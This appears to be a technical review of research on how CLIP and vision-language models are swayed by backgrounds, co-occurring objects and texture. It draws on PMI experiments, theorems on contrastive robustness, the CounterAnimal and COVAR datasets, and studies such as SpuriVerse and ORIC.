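The generator is another possible weakness, because it also learned from existing images and may draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test on real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a small generated picture of another object at a random position, at no more than 10% of the photograph's size, and gave each class pasted objects with a range of PMIs. The correlation was weaker, at $r=0.75$, but the gap between the top and bottom 5% was still 10 points. This test is better evidence that other objects in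 an image affect CLIP's prediction, although a pasted object is not a natural background.

Larger models helped only a little. Among four models trained on the same data, the gap on the generated images shrank from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects worked much better on new pasted images, cutting the gap from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, however, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests measure different things. The model may have learned to ignore small pasted patches, which would not help with a scene where nothing was pasted in.

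The dependence carries over to language models that use CLIP to process images. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, feeds the output of a CLIP image encoder into a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version with a LAION-400M encoder and averaged the PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. The accuracy gap between high-PMI and low-PMI questions was 15 points on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images ($r=0.70$), and 15 points on the open-ended questions of VQAv2, a general test ($r=0.62$). On yes/no questions it was 4 points.

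The public version of LLaVA uses OpenAI's encoder, whose training data are private. With PMI still computed from LAION-400M, LLaVA had gaps of 10 and 13 points on the same two sets of open-ended questions. Different web crawls probably contain similar combinations of things, so public data can help predict a closed model's weaknesses. Replacing the smallest CLIP encoder in LLaVA with the largest narrowed the gaps by less than 2 points, and they did not shrink steadily as encoder size increased.

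Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together, whatever the image shows. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.77 between PMI and the rate of "yes" answers, measured only on questions where "yes" was correct. The same pattern would appear if the model recognised familiar combinations better, so testing for the bias requires questions whose correct answer is "no".

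### When the background wins

These experiments show a dependence on co-occurrence but not how strong a background must be to reverse a prediction. Two theoretical papers address this with the same simplified version of CLIP and reach seemingly opposite conclusions. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that contrastive training protects against spurious correlations, while Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that it does not.

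In the simplified model, each encoder just multiplies its input by a matrix. The loss has no logarithms or exponentials: it is the average affinity of mismatched pairs minus that of matched pairs, plus a penalty on large weights. Xue and colleagues show that after training, the score of an image with features $u_i$ and a text with features $v_j$ is approximately, up to a constant factor,

$$s(u,v)\approx\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j .$$

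Here $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between feature $i$ in the training images and feature $j$ in the training texts. If water tends to appear in images whose texts mention "duck", that covariance is positive, and water in a new image raises its score for "duck" even if the prompt doesn't mention water.

Both papers then consider two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and two kinds of background, $a=1$ and $a=-1$. Each image has one core feature $z_c$ and one non-core feature $z_n$:

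$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_c^2),\qquad z_n\sim\mathcal N(\mu a,\sigma_n^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p$$

The core feature has a mean of 1 or −1 depending on the class, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The non-core feature has a mean of $\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the background, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The background matches the class with probability $p$ in training, but the two are unrelated in the test data.

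Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1 and that the core feature varies more than the background does. It also assumes a large training set, with inputs that have at least on the order of as many dimensions as there are examples. The crucial assumption is a strong background, $\mu\ge(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$. With high probability, the error on images whose background conflicts with their class is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, and the accuracy on images where the two agree is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)$, apart from terms that vanish as the training set grows. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

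$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_c^2+2-2\mu p}{D},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_c^2}{D},\qquad D=\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_n^2}.$$

For example, when $\sigma_c=1$, $\mu=2$, $\sigma_n=0.5$ and $p$ is close to 1, the strong-background condition holds because it requires $\mu$ to be at least 1.5. $D$ is $\sqrt{4+2.25}=2.5$, so $\kappa_1=-1/2.5=-0.4$ and $\kappa_2=-5/2.5=-2$. The model therefore gets at least about 66% of the conflicting images wrong and at least about 98% of the agreeing images right.

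The published proof contains two small mistakes, but its conclusion still holds. It uses $2\mu p-1$ for the covariance between background and class, where the definitions give $\mu(2p-1)$, and it centres a conflicting background at −1 instead of $-\mu$. Recalculating the example with the stated definitions gives an error of 81% on images whose background conflicts with the class and an accuracy of 99.6% on images whose background agrees with it, so the published bounds are correct for this example but loose.

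### Why the two theorems disagree

Xue and colleagues fix the background's mean at $\mu=1$, the same as the object's, and assume that the background hardly varies. With $\sigma_c=1$, their model classifies about 69% of conflicting images correctly, while a supervised classifier trained on the same data gets at most a third of them right. Over all test images, contrastive training reaches at least 81%, close to the 85% maximum for any model.

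The covariance formula accounts for both results. The difference between an image's two class scores is proportional to

$$(1+\sigma_c^2)\,z_c+\mu(2p-1)\,z_n .$$

With $p$ near 1, this averages $1+\sigma_c^2-\mu^2$ for a conflicting image of class 1. The model is wrong more often than right when $\mu^2$ exceeds $1+\sigma_c^2$. Wang and colleagues' condition guarantees this, and Xue and colleagues' choice of $\mu=1$ rules it out. The two theorems assume different background strengths, so both can be true.

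The protection comes from the term $\sigma_c^2$. Cows vary a lot, while the grass behind them looks much the same. To match two photographs of cows with the right captions, a contrastive model has to learn what distinguishes one cow from another, and the grass is little help. A supervised classifier gives both photographs the same label, so its training doesn't push it to learn these differences.

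But this works only if the captions describe the particular cow. If they contain just the word "cow", the weight on the core feature falls from $1+\sigma_c^2$ to 1. The table shows the formula's results for both kinds of caption, with $\sigma_c=1$, $\sigma_n=0.5$ and $p$ close to 1.

| Background mean $\mu$ | Error on conflicting images, detailed captions | Error on conflicting images, captions naming only the class |
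|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 1.41 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |

Xue and colleagues proved the effect of captions for $\mu=1$ and tested it on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The two classes were the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and 99.5% of the training images in each class had backgrounds in shades of one colour. When the captions specified the exact digit, contrastively trained models classified digits on randomly coloured backgrounds better than supervised models did. They did much worse when the captions were vague about the digit. Specifying the shade of the background made almost no difference.

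Wang and colleagues' ColoredCOCO dataset shows nine classes of COCO objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, 80% of the images in each class have a background colour assigned to that class, and the rest have varied colours. In the test data, objects appear on colours other than the one assigned to their class. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and the colour, and compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on images like the training data, then on images with changed colours.

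| Training on ColoredCOCO | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% / 68.3% | 73.1% / 71.2% |
| Contrastive, object in caption | 95.7% / 0.8% | 97.9% / 21.0% |
| Contrastive, object and colour in caption | 94.1% / 0.2% | 97.1% / 1.7% |
| Supervised | 94.4% / 5.3% | 94.8% / 1.3% |

Guessing among nine classes would be right 11% of the time, so most of the fine-tuned models were predicting from the colour rather than just failing to recognise the object. Before fine-tuning, the same models lost less than 2 points. CLIP had no basis for associating these colours with these objects until the new data paired them, which is good evidence that the dependence comes from correlations in the training data.

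The experiment is weaker evidence against Xue and colleagues, because their theory predicts that contrastive training gives little protection when captions lack detail about the individual object. Captions such as "a photo of" followed by the object's name contain no such detail. Wang and colleagues also replaced the captions of coloured digits with exact codes for digit and colour, and contrastive and supervised training did about equally well. That test has the same limitation, since the codes described only the class and the colour. Contrastive training did help in one case, where the ViT-B/16 with object-only captions kept 21% accuracy, against 1.3% for its supervised counterpart.

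### Captions or variety?

Xue and colleagues describe a second protection, which comes from variety across classes. If every photograph captioned "tree" shows green leaves, a model may treat green as part of what makes a tree. A photograph of a wolf in front of a bare tree can correct this if the caption mentions the tree. A supervised classifier is given only the label "wolf", so it learns nothing about trees from that photograph.

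In their model, contrastive training can reach 100% accuracy after the correlation disappears, but the conditions are demanding. If a spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features that appear incidentally in other classes have a third of their usual strength, supervised training reaches at most 60% accuracy. By their formula, the guarantee of 100% accuracy for contrastive training then requires about 3,600 classes, even if the captions mention everything in the image. With twice as many classes, captions must still mention about half of the incidental features. Below that threshold, accuracy is at most 50%.

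Web data may well have enough variety, but Fang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the images matter more for robustness than the captions. In one experiment, they trained an image encoder on about 15 million Flickr photographs without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted versions of it. A CLIP model trained on the full set of photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the classifier without a language model was about as robust as CLIP.

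In another test, which bears on the richness of captions, they replaced the Flickr text for the ImageNet photographs with a template containing only the class name. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, and robustness followed the same trend as before. Xue and colleagues' theory suggests that losing detail should hurt, but Flickr text often lacks the kind of detail the theory is about. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER".

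Xue and colleagues found the opposite on COCO and Conceptual Captions, where replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness. But for this comparison they trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that Fang and colleagues' study is also limited, because its models had low accuracy, and calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Xue's and Fang's groups both tested mainly on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions, and robustness to these changes in style need not imply robustness to unusual backgrounds.

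The choice of test images can change which kind of model appears more robust. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual features than linear classifiers in tests with distractor images that included known ImageNet artefacts. Wang and colleagues found ImageNet-trained networks more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs selected based on CLIP's errors.

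More recent theory has mostly examined the assumptions behind such results and has not settled the dispute. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) allows classes in new data to have different average embeddings from those in training, but it is not specific to images and captions. *TRACER* (2026) notes that linearised losses like the one in both theorems have the same gradients as standard losses, up to a reweighting of the examples. The direction of the effect should therefore carry over to real CLIP better than the percentages. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) questions a more basic assumption of earlier analyses, that the model can represent the true relationship between images and texts at all. An inner product of two vectors of fixed length may not be able to match the PMI of every image-caption pair, and Uesaka and colleagues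 give this as one reason a trained model can fall short of the ideal score.

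## How many zero-shot errors do unusual backgrounds cause?

Much of the evidence so far comes from composites and generated pictures, so it doesn't show how often backgrounds mislead CLIP on real photographs. Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to measure this. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They discarded pictures that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and any in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. Then they labelled each remaining photograph by hand with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass, sky or road.

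A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified the photographs, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names with the default prompt. Wang and colleagues kept the 45 classes in which accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group (7,174 in total), and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group (5,926 in total). The table shows the model's accuracy on five of these classes ("ice bear" is ImageNet's name for the polar bear).

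| Animal | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Ice bear | snow, 97.62% | grass, 70.91% |
| Black swan | water, 93.63% | earth, 68.87% |
| Flamingo | water, 79.70% | sky, 55.45% |
| Vulture | sky, 87.76% | tree, 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | earth, 56.92% | human hand, 17.02% |

Averaged over the 45 classes, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

Hard backgrounds tend to be rare in web data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, for the 100 images that best matched each class name and counted the backgrounds. In 36 of the 44 classes they list, the easy background was more common than the hard one. Ice bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Many of the counts are that small, and in a few classes the hard background was more common. Bramblings, whose easy background is grass, appeared on grass 9 times and against the sky 17 times.

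### A test built from one model's failures

The 30-point gap is larger than the effect of a typical change of background because it compares the best background in each class with the worst. Chance also inflates it, since the same photographs were used to choose those backgrounds and to measure the gap. The groups average about 150 photographs, and when accuracy is near 50%, two equally difficult groups of that size will differ by 5 points or more about 40% of the time. But chance can't explain most of the gap. For the model used to choose the backgrounds, all 45 classes have gaps of at least 10 points, and 35 have gaps above 20.

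Models that played no part in the selection give a fairer estimate. Two of these, with the same ViT-B/32 design as the selecting model, lost 23.5 points (trained on OpenAI's data) and 24.2 points (trained on LAION-2B, which has two billion image-text pairs). The selecting model also lost only 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged its text embeddings over OpenAI's 80 prompt templates. They concluded that the selection had overfitted the single prompt more than the model. The gap reversed in a few classes. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M was 9 points more accurate on the "hard" photographs of beavers.

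Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy group, which seemed to contradict the 2021 finding that CLIP was more robust. Because a test built from CLIP's failures is bound to be hard for CLIP, they repeated the whole selection using the failures of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives accuracy on the easy and hard groups, followed by the drop in points. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets filtered much more strictly than LAION.

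| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 / 75.0 (10.0) | 85.1 / 66.6 (18.4) |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP on DFN-2B | 85.0 / 70.6 (14.4) | 83.4 / 68.8 (14.6) |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.12 / 81.47 (7.65) | 89.88 / 77.21 (12.67) |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP on DataComp-1B | 89.29 / 79.90 (9.39) | 88.87 / 77.06 (11.82) |

The comparison reverses, with each kind of model doing relatively badly on photographs selected through the failures of its own kind, so neither dataset can show which kind depends less on backgrounds in general. CLIP's drop is about as large on CounterAnimal-I as on CounterAnimal, which suggests that selecting photographs with a CLIP model isn't the only cause. Even on CounterAnimal, the best CLIP model, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with 384-pixel images, lost 6.6 points, less than any of the 15 ImageNet networks.

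### Model size, data quantity and filtering

Comparing different CLIP models can separate three influences that usually change together. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls from the easy group to the hard group.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 | | |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 | | |
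| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 | | |
| OpenAI | 16.5 | 15.1 | | |

The drop is smaller for larger models, and among those trained on LAION-2B, the largest in the table has half the drop of the smallest. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million pairs to two billion reduces the drop by less than 2 points. Filtering the data has a much larger effect, with the two filtered datasets giving drops 4 to 7 points smaller than LAION-2B at the same model size.

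The amount of training data may still matter for smaller datasets. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp lost 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for the full set, though the subset model also had a much shorter training run.

These drops shrink partly because better models make fewer mistakes of every kind. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B misclassified 26.8% of easy photographs and 46.8% of hard ones, 1.7 times as many. The larger ViT-bigG/14 made about half as many errors in each group, 12.4% and 23.0%, but its error rate was still 1.9 times as high on photographs with hard backgrounds. Wang and colleagues also compared effective robustness, which adjusts for a model's ordinary accuracy, and found that model size and data filtering still helped more than data quantity.

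### Which regions support the wrong answer?

An accuracy drop between two groups of photographs may not be caused by the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise this objection to CounterAnimal in *Concept Regions Matter*, citing flamingos, whose pose differs between the two groups. They argue that most of the errors are unrelated to the background.

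To show this, they developed a way to find the image regions behind a CLIP score. A Vision Transformer has an embedding for each patch of the image, and their method first groups similar patches into clusters, so that one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer, so that nothing from those patches can reach the final image embedding. No pixels change, which avoids the unnatural cut-outs that complicate other erasure tests. If the affinity is $A$ for the whole image and $A_k$ with cluster $k$ blocked, the weight of that cluster is its share of the total fall:

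$$w_k=\frac{A-A_k}{\sum_j (A-A_j)}$$

Colouring each patch by its cluster's weight gives a heatmap. A standard test of such heatmaps gradually replaces the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet photographs with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster with these heatmaps than with any other method tested, so the highlighted regions matter to the score.

Agarwal and colleagues then made a heatmap of each misclassified photograph for the class CLIP wrongly predicted. They outlined the foreground with a segmentation tool called GroundedSAM and counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap matched the background better than the foreground. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge from the two class names whether the animals look alike.

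In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The figures for background-driven errors were 6.23% in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, which they describe as nearly identical. Confusion between similar-looking classes was far more common, at 60.4%.

These percentages must be shares of the errors and not of the photographs, because 60.4% is more than the proportion of photographs that the model got wrong. Converting them makes the two sets look less alike:

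| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs misclassified | 32.1% | 46.6% |
| Background-driven share of errors | 6.23% | 7.26% |
| Background-driven errors as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Background-driven errors are therefore about 70% more frequent on the hard photographs, but that is an increase of only 1.4 points, about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy. If the method finds every background-driven error, CounterAnimal greatly overstates the problem.

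### Errors the heatmaps can miss

But a background can cause an error without supporting the wrong answer. Suppose a photograph shows an ice bear, and the bear alone would give "brown bear" an affinity 0.01 higher than "ice bear". Snow adds 0.03 to "ice bear", so CLIP classifies the bear correctly on snow. Grass adds nothing to either class, so CLIP answers "brown bear" on grass. The heatmap for "brown bear" highlights the bear, because the bear supports that answer. The error is therefore counted as confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

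CounterAnimal is likely to contain many errors of this kind, because its easy groups are the backgrounds on which CLIP does best. Its errors also tend to leave the correct class ranked close behind the top answer, where a familiar background could be enough to move it into first place. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs was 15.1 points when only the top answer counted, but 2.9 points when the correct class could be anywhere in the top five. Wang and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that confusion goes beyond the top two classes.

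The heatmaps also show only what contributes to the affinity with one class, whereas a prediction depends on the difference in affinity between two. A bear raises the scores for "brown bear" and "ice bear" almost equally, so most of its contribution cancels out. The grass may contribute much less to either score and still determine which is higher. A heatmap of the difference in affinity between the predicted and correct classes would be more informative.

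The definition of foreground also lowers the count. Agarwal and colleagues had GroundedSAM include foreground objects other than the labelled one, so a distracting bucket, for example, would count as foreground. That is reasonable for a study of backgrounds alone, but an object that often accompanies a class is also a non-core feature.

CounterAnimal's gap still doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because differences in pose, distance and lighting remain. The critique is also right that accuracy can hide dependence on the background. In one of its examples, CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, largely because of the water. Neither approach includes a comparison in which the animal stays the same and the background changes.

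### COVAR: the same object in 20 places

Agarwal and colleagues built a second dataset, COVAR, that comes closer to this. They chose 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, submarines and studio couches. They used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place the object from each photograph in 20 settings, including a railway track, a desert, a living room and a calm ocean. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified the 33,000 new images among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

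CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points compared with the original photographs. The drop varied greatly by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

COVAR also allows a check on the heatmap method. The model was right on 52.2% of the edited images, and the heatmap method classed 15.6% of its errors as background-driven, which is about 7.5% of all images. The size of the drop in accuracy implies an error rate of about 24% on the original photographs. If 9.1% of those errors were background-driven, as for ImageNet as a whole, they made up about 2% of images. Changing the background therefore added nearly 24 points of errors, but the method attributes only about 5 of those points to the background.

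The difference may arise because heatmaps miss most of the errors that a new background causes, as in the ice bear example, or because the editing damaged the objects. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the subject intact, but a generative model can still alter fine details such as a lizard's scales. Errors caused by such damage would look just like confusion between similar species. A useful control would be to have Emu2 replace each background with another of the same type, as Sahoo and colleagues did with their Waterbirds composites. Any loss of accuracy would then mostly reflect the editing.

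The settings are also often absurd, such as a great white shark in a living room. The 24-point drop therefore measures sensitivity to extreme changes that ordinary users will rarely encounter.

### Small objects

Agarwal and colleagues made 11 more versions of each edited image, for a total of 396,000. They flipped, rotated, cropped and shifted the images, generated new viewpoints, and shrank the objects by extending the surrounding scene by a factor of up to eight. Shrinking had the largest effect, cutting the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0% and raising the background-driven share of its errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. Background-driven errors then affected about one image in four. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track but predicted "freight car" when the elephant was smaller.

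New viewpoints reduced accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share of errors attributed to the background barely changed, at 16.8%. This is some evidence that the method can distinguish between kinds of failure, and doesn't attribute a larger share of errors to the background whenever a task gets harder.

The effect of size is expected, since people also rely more on the scene when an object is small. It means CounterAnimal probably leaves out the photographs in which backgrounds matter most, because Wang and colleagues removed those where the animal did not fill most of the frame. But part of the increase may be an artefact. When an object covers only one or two patches, a cluster that includes it is likely to include some background too, and the heatmap may then match the background better.

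The next table covers 11 of the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of errors caused by the background.

| Model | New backgrounds | Shrunken objects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% / 14.0% | 22.1% / 38.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% / 15.6% | 25.0% / 33.9% |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 59.7% / 16.9% | 30.1% / 35.5% |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% / 17.8% | 33.5% / 32.7% |
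| DataComp-1B ViT-B/32 | 55.8% / 23.6% | 24.2% / 50.7% |
| DataComp-1B ViT-B/16 | 55.7% / 14.2% | 27.2% / 30.5% |
| DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 | 62.2% / 15.7% | 32.6% / 30.2% |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2% / 15.9% | 39.3% / 30.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5% / 16.5% | 29.1% / 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% / 36.0% | 25.6% / 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% / 20.3% | 36.4% / 39.3% |

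As on CounterAnimal, better models make fewer errors, but the share of errors that the heatmaps attribute to the background hardly changes with model size. Filtered training data help a little. At ViT-L/14, this share is slightly smaller for the model trained on DataComp-1B than for the one trained on LAION-2B. SigLIP 2's errors are more often background-driven than SigLIP's, even in the 512-pixel model, which is much more accurate overall.

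Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The DataComp-1B models fit this conclusion well, with a far higher share for 32-pixel patches than for 16-pixel ones. OpenAI's models fit it only on images with shrunken objects. On images with new backgrounds, the OpenAI model with larger patches had a slightly smaller share.

### Do larger multimodal models have the same problem?

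Language models with a CLIP image encoder may inherit its errors, as the word-pair results for LLaVA suggested. Wang and colleagues tested two early models of this kind on CounterAnimal, with 20 candidate names for each animal. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% on easy photographs to 30.1% on hard ones, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost more, 14.3 points, but it started from 86.4% on the easy photographs. The smaller drops for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are not good evidence of robustness, because their accuracy was already low on the easy photographs.

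*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for spurious correlations in ordinary questions about images. It began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o then attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The paper kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the feature.

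Those 124 cases are only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true proportion is probably higher, because the reviewers saw only the errors that GPT-4o had picked out, and the generated pictures had to reproduce the effect strongly. Background context is one of four categories that together make up 30% of the cases. For example, a person is judged to be wet because they are near a lake. In another 37%, a visually dominant object misled the model, and in the remaining 33%, an object that often appears alongside the wrong answer did so.

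None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would average 40.7%. They scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Part of this gap exists because GPT-4o had got every original question wrong, and other models probably share many of its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a better test because nobody chose them individually for being misclassified. The best model on those pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%.

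Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 25%, and warning it about misleading features raised it to 42%. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures of some of the correlations produced a larger gain, from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions about correlations it had not seen. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, which Yang, Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that models need such shortcuts to do well.

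Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a preference for option B. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that B is the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse's questions, so always choosing it would beat all 15 models on the benchmark. A preference for B would therefore help on SpuriVerse and might hurt on ordinary questions. It can't explain the full score of 78.4%, but results with shuffled options would be more convincing.

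Newer models do not clearly avoid the problem. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that closed models did not significantly outperform open ones when an object's context changed, and that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL could be much more susceptible than older ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 made such errors, and that retraining against them reduced the errors in most tests.

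The most direct comparison is in *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), which took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a COCO photograph, such as a bat on a baseball field. It replaced each object that was present with another present object that fitted the scene less well, and each absent object with another absent one that fitted better. The photographs and correct answers stayed the same. Four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions (by F1, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms) but between 58 and 61 on the new ones, not far above guessing.

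These scenes misled CLIP into giving plausible objects that were absent from the photographs a higher average affinity (0.229) than unexpected objects that were present (0.208), though there were only 25 questions of each kind.

Li, Ling and colleagues then built a larger test of 2,000 questions. GPT-5 missed 29% of the present objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones. The selection favoured objects that covered less of the photograph, so unexpected objects might be harder to see. The table therefore compares objects in the same size range, using POPE, the standard test that supplied the original 50 questions. It shows the percentage of present objects that each model detected.

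| Model and test | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, POPE | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5, unexpected objects | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 80.0% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unexpected objects | 70.0% | 77.7% | 85.2% |

In every size range, both models missed objects that did not fit the scene 10 to 17 points more often than objects that did. The ranges are broad, so size differences within them could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

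## Do texture, style, colour and written words sway the score too?

CLIP can lower its training loss by using any visible property that helps to pick out the right caption, including the background, an object's surface, the picture's style or a word printed in it. Unlike the background, the other properties often belong to the object itself. Stripes help to define a zebra, for example, so a model that uses texture is not necessarily making a mistake.

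### Texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both suggest "cat", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which the model used. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Their set has 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. Researchers leave out the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same category.

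The usual measure is shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}$$

Answers that match neither do not count. People have a shape bias of 96%.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues applied the test to CLIP and to networks trained on ImageNet. The table's last two columns are percentages of all images, calculated from the paper's figures for shape bias and accuracy.

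| Model | Shape bias | Answered with the shape | Answered with the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 15% | 52% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 45.4% | 29% | 35% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 21.0% | 15% | 58% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | 51% | 34% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 60.6% | 52% | 34% |
| The same model fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32.1% | 27% | 56% |

CLIP's larger Vision Transformers usually classify images by shape, but they still classify by texture about a third of the time. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models and found that the CLIP models tend to be more shape-biased.

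The CLIP ResNet-50 is an exception, with slightly less shape bias than its ImageNet counterpart. OpenAI trained its ResNets and Vision Transformers on the same image-text pairs, so the data can't explain the gap between 21% and 60%. Tu and colleagues nevertheless report a strong shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders, such as ResNet. The disagreement may arise because their sample also included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, tested a ConvNeXt and a ViT-B/16, both trained on LAION-400M, and found only a marginal difference in shape bias. The ViT-B/16 reached just 46.4%, so not all CLIP Vision Transformers favour shape over texture.

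Fine-tuning can reverse the preference. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the 336-pixel model in the table still matched one of the two cues about as often as before, but its matches were now mostly to the texture. To test whether the ImageNet photographs were responsible, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on them in two ways, with ordinary supervised training on class labels and with CLIP's contrastive loss.

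| Shape bias | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned on class labels | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the contrastive loss | 56.1% | 44.8% |

The photographs were the same, so most of the loss of shape bias must come from the training method. Tu and colleagues suggest that keeping the link between image and text embeddings preserves the bias. That may be true of fine-tuning, but the CLIP ResNet-50 shows that learning from text doesn't create a shape bias in every network.

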